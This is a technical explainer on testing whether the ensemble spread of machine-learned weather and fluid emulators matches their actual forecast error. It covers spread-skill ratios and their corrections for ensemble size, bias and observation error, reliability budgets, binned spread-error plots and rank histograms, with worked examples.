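# Does the Ensemble Spread of Learned Physical Simulators Match Their Real Error, and How Is This Tested?

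## What an emulator's ensemble is and what its spread should mean

An emulator, or learned surrogate, is a neural network trained to reproduce the output of a physical simulation, or a record of a physical system, with a small fraction of the simulation's computation. Meteorologists use emulators to forecast the weather, and engineers and physicists use them in place of slow solvers for fluids, materials and robots. A single prediction doesn't show how wrong it may be, so many developers generate an ensemble, a set of predictions for the same case, and call each prediction a member. Users take a small spread among the members as a sign that the forecast is trustworthy and a large one as a warning. Whether the spread matches the actual error has to be tested, and the test requires knowing what the spread should equal.

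### Two emulators

AIFS ENS is the machine-learned ensemble that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs alongside its physics-based model, the IFS. The current version went into service on 12 May 2026. Its model card, ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, lists 51 members, four runs a day and a range of 15 days. ECMWF trained the network first on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2022 and then on its own operational analyses for 2018 to 2024. ERA5 is a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather on a regular grid by using scattered observations to correct a physics model's short forecasts. Weather emulators around the world train on ERA5. The first data from its successor, ERA6, will not appear until towards the end of 2027, according to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026). A reanalysis is an estimate, so an emulator that matched ERA5 perfectly would reproduce its errors.

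The fluid example, from *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues, 2026), is a simulation of smoke rising in a two-dimensional box. The state of the box is the smoke density and the two components of velocity at each point of a 64-by-64 grid. Each simulation starts from a random smoke pattern and has its own buoyancy, a number between 0.2 and 0.8 that the emulator receives as an input. The emulator was trained on 200 simulations of 321 frames each, with another 20 held back for testing.

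Both networks predict one short step at a time: six hours of weather for AIFS ENS and four frames for the smoke network. To predict further ahead, the user feeds each output back in as the next input. This is called a rollout, and how far ahead a prediction reaches is its lead time. A 15-day weather forecast takes 60 steps, as ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* explains, and a 100-frame smoke rollout takes 25. One-step training always starts from a true state, but after the first step a rollout starts each step from the network's own imperfect output, so errors carry over from one step to the next.

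The spread of an ensemble is the standard deviation of the members about their own mean, averaged over many cases as the next section specifies. The error is the root-mean-square distance between the ensemble mean and the truth. If the truth behaves statistically like one more member, spread and error are equal, apart from a small correction for the number of members. An ensemble with less spread than error is underdispersed, and one with more is overdispersed.

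### Where the uncertainty comes from

Weather forecasts go wrong partly because nobody knows the starting state exactly. Observations are sparse and noisy, and small errors in the starting state grow.

Forecasts also go wrong because the grid leaves out small-scale processes. A thunderstorm smaller than a grid cell of about 30 kilometres does not appear in the state that the emulator receives, so two atmospheres that look identical on the grid can develop differently. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Google DeepMind's weather emulator FGN, treats such unresolved processes as random "from the perspective of a model", whatever the underlying physics may be.

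The remaining source is the network's own error, which comes from finite training data, an imperfect training procedure and limited capacity. In machine learning, this part is called epistemic, meaning that more data or better training could reduce it. Randomness that no better network could remove given the same inputs is called aleatoric.

The sources are hard to pull apart in practice. Leutbecher and Palmer (2008) pointed out that estimating the starting state itself requires a forecast model, so errors in the model contaminate the starting state. Developers can still separate the randomness that they put into an ensemble. Hu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting*, drew eight sets of network weights, θ, and ran each with six perturbations of the atmospheric state, η, for 48 members in all. The variance of the one-step forecast *x*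 then splits exactly:

$$\operatorname{Var}(x)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\operatorname{Var}_\eta(x\mid\theta)\right]+\operatorname{Var}_\theta\left[\mathbb{E}_\eta(x\mid\theta)\right]$$

The first term is the scatter among members that share a set of weights, and the second is the scatter among the mean forecasts from different sets of weights. Hu and colleagues note that this split describes their model and is not the only way to divide the atmosphere's real uncertainty by cause.

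*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026) tests a second system, an emulator that forecasts directly from raw observations. The paper adds noise to the encoder, which builds the starting state, and applies dropout, which switches off random units of the network, in the part that steps the state forward. At lead time zero, when only the encoder noise acts, the spread was 0.60 times the error. After one day the total spread was 1.03 times the error, almost a perfect match, but the spread from the encoder noise alone was only 0.37 times the error, and by day 10 it had fallen to 0.20 times. A starting state with too little spread should leave the forecast with too little as well, so the dropout, which is meant to represent the network's mistakes, is probably also making up for starting-state uncertainty that the encoder noise fails to supply.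 Comparing total spread with total error cannot detect this.

### The ideal when the simulator is deterministic

The smoke simulation has no hidden weather. Its equations contain no random terms, and the emulator receives the exact state and the exact buoyancy. An imperfect starting state and unresolved physics therefore drop out, and only the network's own error is left. Greenbury and colleagues write the ideal forecast as a point mass,

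$$p(x_{\text{out}}\mid x_{\text{in}},c)=\delta\big(x_{\text{out}}-f_{\text{sim}}(x_{\text{in}},c)\big)$$

where *x*<sub>in</sub> is the current state, *c* the simulation's fixed parameters, *f*<sub>sim</sub> the simulator, and δ a distribution with all its probability on one value. Every member of a perfect emulator's ensemble would be the same, with zero spread and zero error. This holds at frame 100 as much as at frame 1. Chaos does not alter it, because chaos amplifies a difference that already exists and an exact starting state contains none. What chaos does amplify is the network's own small mistakes in the early steps of a rollout.

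So any spread in the smoke ensemble has to describe the network's mistakes. If the weights and the input are fixed, the error in the ensemble mean is not random, so the spread can be right only over a collection of cases. Among inputs that the network handles in much the same way, the truth falls at varying distances from the prediction, and the spread should match the typical distance. The spread should also shrink as the network improves, halving if further training halves the error on the smoke flow, whereas a weather ensemble has to keep some spread however good the network becomes.

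Even with simulated data, an emulator can easily fail to receive the exact state. Another of Greenbury and colleagues' test systems is a superfluid stirred by a laser that sweeps back and forth. The emulator is not given the time, so when the laser's phase is unclear from a single frame, more than one future is possible. More generally, Diaconu, Cranmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Retrofitting of Learned Simulators* that emulators usually run on coarser grids and longer time steps than the solvers that produced their training data. States that differ in the solver can then be identical in the emulator's input, and a chaotic system will drive them apart. The emulator's input should therefore be checked before a point mass is treated as the ideal.

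### Four ways to make members

The oldest method is to perturb the starting state and run the same network from each version. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models (2025)* compares four kinds of perturbation, with 50 members each, on the Pakistan floods and the China heatwave of August 2022. They range from independent random numbers to bred vectors, which are patterns of difference that have grown quickly in the model's own recent forecasts. The method needs no retraining, but the network never varies, so the ensemble doesn't represent the network's own errors. Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that networks trained to minimise squared error also produce overly smooth fields, which reduces the differences among members. Spread can also be too large, as in the first version of AIFS ENS, which took its starting perturbations from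 the physics-based ensemble and was overdispersed for a range of upper-air variables. Lang and Magnusson think these perturbations were the likely cause, since ECMWF had designed them for a model with larger errors than the emulator's. For version 2, ECMWF lists the unperturbed IFS control analysis as the starting state, so the first version's spread is a poor guide to the second's.

Another method is to train several networks on the same data from different random initial weights. The networks should agree where the data determine the answer, but may differ elsewhere. Alet and colleagues trained four networks for FGN, each taking about 490 chip-days of computing, and took 14 ensemble members from each. Methods that need less computing draw many sets of weights from a single trained network, as Hu and colleagues do, or use dropout. None of these methods can reveal a mistake that all the networks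 share.

Noise injection needs only one network. For each member, the user draws a new vector of random numbers, which the network uses to make small adjustments to its internal calculations. In the version Diaconu and colleagues describe, a small auxiliary network converts the vector into factors that rescale and shift the signals inside each layer. FGN uses only 32 random numbers per step and applies them across the whole globe, which encourages members to differ in large coherent patterns rather than in small-scale noise. The network learns the size of the spread by training with a loss such as the CRPS, which rewards members for being near the truth and for differing from one another by the right amount. AIFS ENS and the smoke ensemble also make members this way.

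Diffusion and flow-matching models also start from random numbers, but they turn the noise itself into the prediction. A diffusion model starts with a field of pure noise and removes the noise over repeated passes through the network, leaving a plausible next state. A different initial noise field gives a different ensemble member. The best-known weather example is *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023), which makes 15-day forecasts in 12-hour steps. Flow matching defines a straight path from noise to data, (1 − *t*) × noise + *t* × data, and trains the network to predict the direction of the path at any *t* between 0 and 1. To make a member, the user starts from new noise at *t* = 0 and follows the predicted directions to *t* = 1. Greenbury and colleagues used 50 steps, and a smoke prediction took about 715 milliseconds, compared with 15 milliseconds for the network with injected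 noise.

Developers often combine methods. FGN uses both separately trained networks and injected noise, and the first version of AIFS ENS used injected noise along with perturbed starting states.

### What a wrong spread costs

Almeida and colleagues recall the standard rule for acting on a forecast, which is to act when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. Suppose a town can put up flood barriers for €10,000 to avoid €100,000 of damage. It should act whenever the probability of a flood exceeds 10%. The ensemble mean for the river level is 4 metres, the town floods at 5, and forecasts of this kind have a typical error of 1 metre. If the errors are normally distributed, the probability of a flood is 16%, so the town should put up the barriers. But if the ensemble's spread is half a metre, the probability calculated from it is only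 2%, and the town does nothing. Over many such occasions, it loses an average of €16,000 each time, which is €6,000 more than the barriers would have cost.

Too much spread causes harm that is harder to notice. Suppose an engineer uses an emulator to check a component that must stay below 100 °C, and rejects any design with more than a 1% chance of exceeding the limit. The predicted peak is 80 °C with a typical error of 8 °C, so the chance is 0.6% and the design is acceptable. If the ensemble's spread is 16 °C, the calculated chance is 11%, and the engineer either pays for unnecessary cooling or goes back to the slow simulator that the emulator was meant to replace.

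Whether too small a spread understates or overstates the chance of a flood depends on which side of the threshold the mean lies. If the mean forecast had been above 5 metres, too small a spread would have overstated the chance.

### Right on average and right case by case

An ensemble's spread can match its error on average over a year of forecasts and still be wrong nearly every day. If half of all days are settled, with a typical temperature error of 1 °C, and half are unsettled, with a typical error of 3 °C, the root-mean-square error over all days is √5, or about 2.2 °C. An ensemble with a spread of 2.2 °C every day is therefore calibrated on average. But its spread is more than twice as large as it should be on settled days and a quarter too small on unsettled ones, when people most need the warning, and it doesn't show which kind of day is coming. A better ensemble would have a spread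 of 1 °C on settled days and 3 °C on unsettled ones. Showing when errors are likely to be larger is much of the reason for running a weather ensemble, because, as Leutbecher and Palmer note, the actual uncertainty depends on the flow.

A real system can have one of these properties without the other. *Singular vector ensemble forecasting systems and the prediction of flow dependent uncertainty* (Jewson, Ambaum and Ziehmann) discusses earlier results for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, in which forecasts improved when forecasters corrected the average spread and its variation from case to case separately, instead of multiplying both by a single factor.

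Extra spread also doesn't make up for spread in the wrong places. In a subset of Hu and colleagues' tropical-cyclone forecasts from 2023, members with perturbed atmospheric states had 29% lower position errors than members with different network weights, even though they were closer together. Hu and colleagues chose the subset because it showed this kind of contrast, so the 29% is not an estimate of the usual gain.

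A single forecast is not enough to tell whether its spread was right. There is only one true outcome to compare it with, and that outcome may fall near the ensemble mean by luck even when the uncertainty was large. Testing whether the spread is right from case to case therefore requires grouping many forecasts by predicted spread and measuring the error in each group.

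## Comparing spread with error: the derivation, the corrections and the blind spots

The most common test of an ensemble divides its average spread by its average error over many past forecasts. Forecasters call the result the spread-skill ratio, where "skill" means the error of the ensemble mean. The target is 1. A ratio below 1 normally indicates underdispersion (too little spread for the error), and a ratio above 1 indicates overdispersion (too much). The target comes from a short derivation, and most of the ways the ratio can mislead come from the assumptions behind that derivation.

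### Why the target is 1

Let the ensemble have *n* members, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>n</sub>, and let *y* be the truth. If the truth and the members are exchangeable, swapping them leaves their joint statistics unchanged, so the truth differs from a member by as much, on average, as two members differ from each other. Let 2*v* be the mean squared difference between any two of these *n* + 1 values.

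The variance of the members, computed with *n* − 1, equals half the average squared difference over all pairs of members, so its expected value is *v*. The error takes one more step. The average squared distance from the truth to the individual members splits into the squared error of the ensemble mean and the scatter of the members about that mean:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y-x_i)^2=(y-\bar{x})^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

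The left side has an expected value of 2*v*. The last term is the members' variance computed with *n*, which has an expected value of *v*(*n* − 1)/*n*. Subtracting it leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\bar{x})^2\big]=2v-\frac{n-1}{n}v=\frac{n+1}{n}\,v$$

The expected squared error of the ensemble mean is therefore (*n* + 1)/*n* times the mean ensemble variance. With 10 members the factor is 1.1, so a variance of 4 corresponds to a squared error of 4.4. Taking square roots, a spread of 2 corresponds to an error of 2.10. The extra error arises because the mean of ten members is an estimate of the mean of an unlimited ensemble. With 50 members, the error is 1% larger than the spread.

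Leutbecher and Palmer gave this result for members and truth drawn independently. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, credit Fortin and colleagues (2014) with a proof that requires only that the members and the truth be exchangeable. This weaker condition suits real forecasts better, because the members and the truth all rise together in a warm week. The derivation requires neither a normal distribution nor any particular physics, so it applies to fluids as well as to weather. *Lost in Latent Space* (2025), a study of emulators for simulated physical systems, uses the same ratio with the same correction.

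### Counting members and averaging cases

The corrected ratio in its usual form, which Price and colleagues use for GenCast, is

$$\text{ratio}=\sqrt{\frac{n+1}{n}}\times\frac{\text{spread}}{\text{error}}$$

Some software computes the variance by dividing by *n* instead of *n* − 1, which multiplies it by (*n* − 1)/*n*. The correction inside the square root then becomes (*n* + 1)/(*n* − 1) (Roberts and Leutbecher, 2024, *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies*). For 10 members it is 11/9 instead of 11/10. *Defining error accumulation in ML atmospheric simulators* (2024) divides by *n*, applies no correction and still gives 1 as the target, although by its definition a perfect ensemble would have a ratio of 0.90 with 10 members and 0.98 with 50. Anyone comparing ratios from two papers should check both definitions first.

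The order of averaging also matters. Because the identity concerns variances, the evaluator has to average the variances over all cases and then take the square root. For the settled and unsettled days of the previous section, with variances of 1 and 9, the average variance is 5 and the spread is 2.24, which equals the root-mean-square error. Averaging the standard deviations, 1 and 3, gives a spread of only 2, so a perfect ensemble appears to have a ratio of 0.89 instead of 1. Fortin and colleagues pointed out this mistake in 2014. Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, explain it by Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average. The mistake therefore makes the spread look too small, and the underestimate is largest where uncertainty varies most.

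As with days, averaging over grid cells needs to come before dividing spread by error. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023), which introduced the partly learned weather model NeuralGCM, follows this order for its global ratio and calculates separate local ratios for maps. The maps are useful because too much spread in the tropics and too little in the storm tracks can still produce a global ratio of 1.

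### How a small ensemble hides a fault

The factor (*n* + 1)/*n* is right for a perfect ensemble. For an imperfect one it pulls the ratio towards 1. Let *k* be the variance of the members divided by the squared error that the ensemble mean would have with infinitely many members, so that √*k* is the true ratio. With *n* members, the squared error grows by 1/*n* of the member variance, and the squared corrected ratio becomes

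$$\text{ratio}^2=\frac{(n+1)\,k}{n+k}$$

If the true ratio is 0.5, then *k* is 0.25, and two members give √(0.75/2.25), or 0.58. The part of the error that comes from averaging too few members is always in proportion to the spread, whatever else is wrong with the ensemble. The fewer the members, the larger this part, and the closer the ratio moves to its target. Overdispersion shrinks even more:

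| True ratio | Ratio with 2 members | With 10 members | With 50 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.77 | 1.94 |

An alternative correction avoids the problem. Instead of multiplying the spread, the NeuralGCM paper subtracts the surplus from the squared error:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{spread}}{\sqrt{\text{error}^2-\text{spread}^2/n}}$$

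In expectation, the denominator is the error of an infinite ensemble's mean, so the formula recovers the true ratio at any evaluation ensemble size. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) also uses it. The formula is noisy when a small ensemble has far too much spread, because it then subtracts one large number from another, and a modest sampling error in either can change the result a lot. With 50 members the choice of formula hardly matters, but two developers who each test with two or four members could report quite different ratios for the same emulator.

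### Bias and errors in the reference

A mean bias is an error that does not average out over the test cases, such as forecasts that run 0.75 °C too warm on average. It adds its square to the squared error but nothing to the spread. Suppose the spread is 1 °C, which matches the random part of the error. The total error is then √(1 + 0.75²), or 1.25 °C, and the ratio of spread to error is 0.8. The ensemble looks underdispersed, though its only fault is the bias. *Lost in Latent Space* therefore interprets a ratio below 1 as a sign of either bias or underdispersion.

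Raising the spread to 1.25 °C would bring the ratio to 1, but the ensemble would then be both biased and overdispersed. Rodwell (2016), in *Using ensemble data assimilation to diagnose flow-dependent forecast reliability*, warns against inflating the variance in this way. Dirkson and Buehner constructed a synthetic example in which the members averaged 0.3 too low and had a variance of 1.09 over all cases, compared with 1 for the truth. The excess variance of 0.09 equals the squared bias, so the spread matched the error.

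Subtracting the mean bias before the comparison removes the constant part of the error, but many errors depend on the situation. Gallant and Wilson point out that a mistake shared by all the separately trained networks adds to the error but not to the spread. This holds even if the mistake averages zero over the test set.

Estimating the bias from only a few cases distorts the ratio of spread to error. A mean bias calculated from the same forecasts it corrects fits them slightly too well. Roberts and Leutbecher show that with *M* independent years this multiplies the mean squared error by (*M* − 1)/*M*, while leaving out the year under test multiplies it by *M*/(*M* − 1). With five years, a perfect ensemble would have a ratio of about 1.12 by the first method and 0.89 by the second. They suggest subtracting each member's own long-term mean from that member, which gives the members and the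 observations the same sampling error, so the ratio needs no further correction.

The reference can be wrong too. If the evaluator compares forecasts with observations whose errors are independent of the forecast, the observation error variance adds to the squared error. A true forecast error of 1 and an observation error of 0.5 give an apparent error of 1.12, so a perfect ensemble appears to have a spread-error ratio of 0.89. A reference built with the same forecast model can have the opposite effect, because it shares some of the forecast's errors and makes them look smaller. Weather emulators trained on ERA5 are usually tested against it too. A ratio of 1 then means that the spread matches the distance from ERA5, and a user interested in the temperature at a particular station would also have to allow for ERA5's own errors. This problem doesn't arise with simulated fluids, because the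 simulator's output is the truth by definition.

Rodwell and colleagues developed the reliability budget to keep these contributions apart. It divides the mean squared departure of the ensemble mean from the observations into four terms:

$$\text{Depar}^2=\text{Bias}^2+\text{EnsVar}+\text{ObsUnc}^2+\text{Residual}$$

EnsVar is the mean ensemble variance, already multiplied by the finite-ensemble factor, and ObsUnc² is the variance that the forecasting centre assigns to observation errors. The residual is what remains of the squared departure after subtracting the squared bias, EnsVar and ObsUnc², and a positive residual suggests too little spread. Suppose the squared departure is 2.0, the squared bias 0.3 and the observation error variance 0.5. EnsVar should then be 1.2. If it is 0.9, the residual is 0.3 and the ratio is √(0.9/1.2), or 0.87. Without the corrections for bias and observation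 error, the ratio would be √(0.9/2.0), or 0.67. The evaluator has to calculate the bias at each location before averaging, or a warm bias in one place will cancel a cold bias in another.

Rodwell used the budget on 12-hour forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based system between November 2013 and May 2015. He selected 54 occasions with a trough over the Rockies and unstable air ahead of it, a pattern that tends to produce large thunderstorm systems and poor forecasts for Europe several days later. For winds at aircraft cruising height around the Great Lakes, the residual was roughly twice the ensemble variance, so the spread was only about 0.58 times the error left after removing bias and observation error. The residual would also have been positive if the centre had underestimated the observation error, but Rodwell thought this unlikely because aircraft wind measurements are accurate and were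 plentiful in the region. For five-day forecasts from the same weather pattern, the ordinary comparison of spread and error showed no statistically significant shortfall in spread near western Europe. By then the errors had interacted and dispersed, which makes such a fault much harder to trace.

### When spread equals error by cancellation

Removing the bias and allowing for observation error still doesn't make a ratio of 1 sufficient. Dirkson and Buehner show why by considering how much the forecasts and the truth vary over the whole test period, which they call their climatological variance. Let σ<sub>x</sub>² be this variance for a single member and σ<sub>y</sub>² for the truth. Let *r* be the correlation between two members over the test period, and *R* the correlation between a member and the truth. For a large, unbiased ensemble,

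$$\text{spread}^2=\sigma_x^2(1-r)$$

$$\text{error}^2=\sigma_y^2+r\sigma_x^2-2R\,\sigma_x\sigma_y$$

Exchangeability requires σ<sub>x</sub> = σ<sub>y</sub> and *r* = *R*, which makes the two expressions equal, but many other combinations also make them equal. For example, if the truth has a variance of 1, each member has a variance of 1.44, the member-truth correlation is 0.7 and the inter-member correlation is 0.736, then the squared spread is 1.44 × 0.264 = 0.38 and the squared error is 1 + 1.06 − 1.68 = 0.38. The ratio is 1, even though the members vary more than the truth does.

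This would matter to a user because the ensemble mean tends to be too far from normal. In the example, when the mean is 2 units above normal, the truth averages 1.6 units above. If all the quantities are Gaussian, the typical error is then 0.71, while the spread is 0.62. When the mean is close to normal, the typical error is 0.58, so the same spread is slightly too large. The ensemble therefore has too much spread in ordinary conditions and too little in unusual ones, and the two faults cancel over the whole test period.

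Dirkson and Buehner ran more extreme versions with 50 members and 100,000 synthetic cases. With a member variance of 4, again against 1 for the truth, spread equalled error and even the rank histogram (explained in the next section) was flat, yet the ensemble greatly overestimated the chance of extreme events. With a member variance of 0.6, the ensemble again passed both tests but underestimated that chance. Lang and Magnusson say that training on squared error tends to make an emulator's fields too smooth, and such an emulator could plausibly have too little variance of this kind.

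A ratio below 1 can also lead developers to the wrong correction. In one example that Dirkson and Buehner take from earlier work, the members' standard deviation is twice that of the truth, and both correlations are 0.9. The squared spread is 0.4 and the squared error is 1, giving a ratio of 0.63, which suggests that the ensemble needs more spread. The right correction is to halve every member's departure from normal, which reduces both the squared spread and the squared error to 0.1 and makes the ensemble fully reliable. Adding random noise to the members until the ratio reached 1 would leave the squared error at 1, ten times as large as necessary. A ratio above 1 is a safer guide. In the unbiased cases that Dirkson and Buehner calculated, it always went with a need to reduce the spread, though sometimes the ensemble mean needed rescaling as well.

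They propose replacing the single comparison with three statistics, calculated at each location and lead time:

$$\Delta\mu=\mu_x-\mu_y,\qquad \Delta\sigma^2=\sigma_x^2-\sigma_y^2,\qquad \Delta\rho=r-R$$

The first is the mean bias. The second shows whether single members vary as much as the truth over the test period. The third compares how well the members predict one another with how well they predict the truth. When the reference is a set of observations, the evaluator subtracts the observation error variance from σ<sub>y</sub>² before using it. All three should be zero, and because they are separate numbers, they can't cancel one another. In the example with a member variance of 1.44, they are 0, 0.44 and 0.036, so the main fault is excessive variability. But they cover only means, variances and correlations, so all three could be zero even if the shape of the distribution were wrong.

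This cancellation occurs in practice. Dirkson and Buehner examined five-day temperature forecasts for a level less than a kilometre above the ground, made by Canada's operational 20-member physics-based ensemble over two summer months. In a large part of the southeastern United States, the members generally varied substantially more than the analysed temperature, but the reliability budget was statistically indistinguishable from zero. With the mean bias removed, the rank histogram was nearly flat, yet temperatures in the top 5% of the local range occurred less often than the ensemble predicted. Dirkson and Buehner saw similar behaviour off British Columbia and west of Greenland, but they chose the US region to illustrate the problem, so the example doesn't show how common cancellation is. They leave a comparison with AI-based ensembles to future work.

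### Testing whether spread follows error from case to case

All these statistics are averages over the whole test period, whereas a binned spread-error plot tests whether forecasts with larger spread have larger errors. The evaluator sorts the forecasts for one lead time by spread, divides them into bins of equal size, and plots the root-mean-square error in each bin against the root-mean-square spread. *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (2026), for example, uses bins of 100 forecasts in a study of a small mathematical model that stands in for the atmosphere. After the correction for ensemble size, the points should lie on the diagonal. A flat line would mean that the variation in spread contains no information about the error.

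With a small ensemble, though, even perfect forecasts produce a line that is too flat. The spread of ten members is a noisy estimate. The bin with the largest spreads contains some cases that really are uncertain and others whose members happened to fall far apart, so its average error is smaller than its average spread. At the other end, the error is larger than the spread. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, derive the slope that a perfect ensemble should have when squared error is regressed on ensemble variance *s*²:

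$$\text{slope}=1-\frac{\text{variance of the sampling noise in } s^2}{\text{total variance of } s^2}$$

For the settled and unsettled days, with variances of 1 and 9 and normally distributed members, the expected slope is 0.64 with 10 members and 0.91 with 51. When the real uncertainty changes less from day to day, noise makes up more of the variation in the ensemble variance, which lowers the slope. In one of Spaeth and Roberts' synthetic experiments, the variance typically differs from its average by only about a quarter of that average, and the formula gives a slope of 0.24 for 11 members and 0.89 for 250.

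The evaluator can calculate the expected slope without observations by estimating the noise from the ensemble members. Spaeth and Roberts applied the method to ECMWF's physics-based forecasts of temperature in the fourth week ahead, for starting dates from January to April in the years 2005 to 2024. They first treated each of the ten members in turn as the truth, which makes the ensemble perfect by construction, and the slopes matched the formula almost exactly. When they used ERA5 as the truth instead, the slope differed significantly from its expected value over only about 15% of the area, compared with the 5% or so that chance alone would produce. An evaluator who expected a slope of 1 would have found faults in forecasts that were mostly sound. The same noise also makes real faults harder to detect, so passing this test is only weak evidence that a small ensemble is reliable.

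Cases must also be grouped by something known in advance. Gallant and Wilson trained ten networks to predict the daily flow of 269 rivers in western Canada. When they grouped days by observed flow, the predictions for the top tenth were too low by an average of 1.30 millimetres a day. When they grouped days by predicted flow, the predictions for the top tenth were too low by only 0.25. A day is more likely to fall in the top tenth of observed flows if the network underpredicted it, so grouping by the outcome creates a bias that no forecaster could have corrected. Testing an ensemble only on storms that turned out to be severe creates the same bias.

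Many older studies summarised the relationship by the correlation between spread and the size of the error. Even a perfect ensemble scores well below 1 on this measure. Suppose an ensemble has exactly the right spread every day, 1 °C on settled days and 3 °C on unsettled ones, with normally distributed errors. The correlation between its spread and the absolute error is only 0.51, because on many unsettled days the ensemble mean happens to be nearly right. If the typical error on unsettled days were 1.5 °C instead, the correlation would fall to 0.25, even with the spread still exactly right. With normal errors, the correlation cannot exceed 0.80, however much the spread varies. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, made the general point that the correlation should be higher where the spread varies more from day to day, and that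 the spread is most informative when it is unusually large or small.

A low correlation therefore has two possible explanations: poor spread or steady weather. To separate them, Hopson (2014), in *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship*, first checks whether the spread varies enough to justify running an ensemble, then how close the correlation comes to the limit for a perfect ensemble with that much variation. In tests on temperatures in the western United States and the flow of the Brahmaputra, statistical correction made the ensembles more reliable, bringing them up to the standard of a perfect one on the second measure, but it could also make them less informative by reducing how much the spread varied.

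The correlation between spread and error is limited because a given spread corresponds to a range of errors. If the spread is 2 °C and the errors are normal, a tenth of the errors will be smaller than 0.25 °C and another tenth larger than 3.3 °C. Van Schaeybroeck and Vannitsem (2015), in *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread*, conclude that a prediction of error based on spread should itself be a probability distribution. They also propose a test that uses the logarithms of spread and error. An error is the spread multiplied by a random factor, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the scatter is the same at every spread and an ordinary straight-line fit is valid. For ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over Europe, the relationship in the upper atmosphere was consistent with perfect reliability at intermediate lead times.

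Machine-learning researchers often test only whether the spread ranks cases correctly by error. They discard the cases with the largest spread and measure how far the error of the rest falls. In Gallant and Wilson's river forecasts, discarding the top 10% by spread cut the root-mean-square error to 29% of its original value, compared with 14% for a perfect ranking. But discarding the days with the highest predicted flow, without using the spread, cut the error to 35%, so most of the apparent success arose because large flows have large errors. The actual errors were also about two to four times the spread, and the gap widened at high flows, so no single multiplier could have corrected it.

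## Rank histograms and interval coverage: testing the whole distribution

Spread and error are both averages of squares, so comparing them reveals little about the shape of the forecast distribution. A rainfall ensemble could have the right variance and still understate the chance of a downpour, because its members are spread symmetrically around their mean while real rainfall has a long upper tail. Rank histograms and interval coverage record where the truth falls among the members, so they test the shape as well.

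### Building a rank histogram

Suppose a four-member ensemble forecasts the day's rainfall at one place. For each past forecast, the evaluator counts how many members predicted less rain than was observed. The observation's rank is that count plus one, so it runs from 1 (below every member) to 5 (above every member).

| Day | Sorted members (mm) | Truth (mm) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1, 3, 4, 7 | 3.5 | 3 |
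| Tuesday | 0, 2, 5, 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Wednesday | 2, 3, 3, 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Thursday | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 or 4, at random |

After a few hundred forecasts, the evaluator plots how often each rank occurred.

Thursday's truth ties with three members. The usual remedy is to break ties at random:

$$\text{rank}=1+(\text{members below the truth})+U$$

where *U* is a random whole number between 0 and the number of members equal to the truth. Ties matter a great deal for rain. Lemaire, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *RainAtlas*, tested networks that turn ERA5's coarse rainfall into maps with a 2-kilometre grid. In randomly chosen training areas, between 83% and 97% of the grid cells were dry. If every dry observation received rank 1, the first bin would hold at least 83% of such cases however good the forecasts were. Lemaire and colleagues therefore set amounts below 0.1 mm to zero in both forecasts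 and observations, and then break the ties at random.

If the truth and the members are exchangeable, the truth is equally likely to have any rank, because swapping it with a member leaves their joint statistics unchanged. With *n* members, each of the *n* + 1 ranks has probability 1/(*n* + 1), or 20% for four members, and the histogram should be flat apart from chance variation. Bröcker and Kantz (2011), in *The concept of exchangeability in ensemble forecasting*, argue that independence is probably too narrow an assumption and that rank histograms remain valid without it.

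Common faults give the rank histogram recognizable shapes. A U shape usually means that the ensemble has too little spread, so the truth falls outside it too often. With normal errors and four members whose standard deviation is half what it should be, the truth lies outside their range in 63% of cases, compared with 40% for a perfect ensemble. If the standard deviation is twice what it should be, the figure is 23% and the histogram is dome-shaped. A slope indicates bias. When forecasts are too wet, for example, the truth tends to have a low rank, so the bars get shorter from left to right. An L shape, in which the first bin is much taller than the rest, can mean that nearly all the members are too high or that the evaluator has mishandled ties.

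### How bad forecasts can produce a flat histogram

Hamill's *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) showed that unreliable forecasts can produce a flat histogram. His example, as Dirkson and Buehner summarise it, mixes forecasts with opposite biases and forecasts with too much spread.

In this example, the ensemble is very large and the truth always comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a third of cases the members have a mean of −0.5, and in another third a mean of 0.5, both with the correct standard deviation. In the remaining third, the mean is correct but the standard deviation is 1.3. The table gives the calculated percentage of truths that fall in each fifth of the forecast distribution, from lowest to highest.

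| Forecasts | Lowest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred too low | 9.0 | 13.6 | 17.7 | 23.1 | 36.6 |
| Centred too high | 36.6 | 23.1 | 17.7 | 13.6 | 9.0 |
| Too much spread | 13.7 | 23.4 | 25.8 | 23.4 | 13.7 |
| All together | 19.8 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 19.8 |

The combined histogram is flat to within half a percentage point, even though none of the forecasts has the right distribution. The spread-skill ratio is 1.03, so it would not reveal the fault either.

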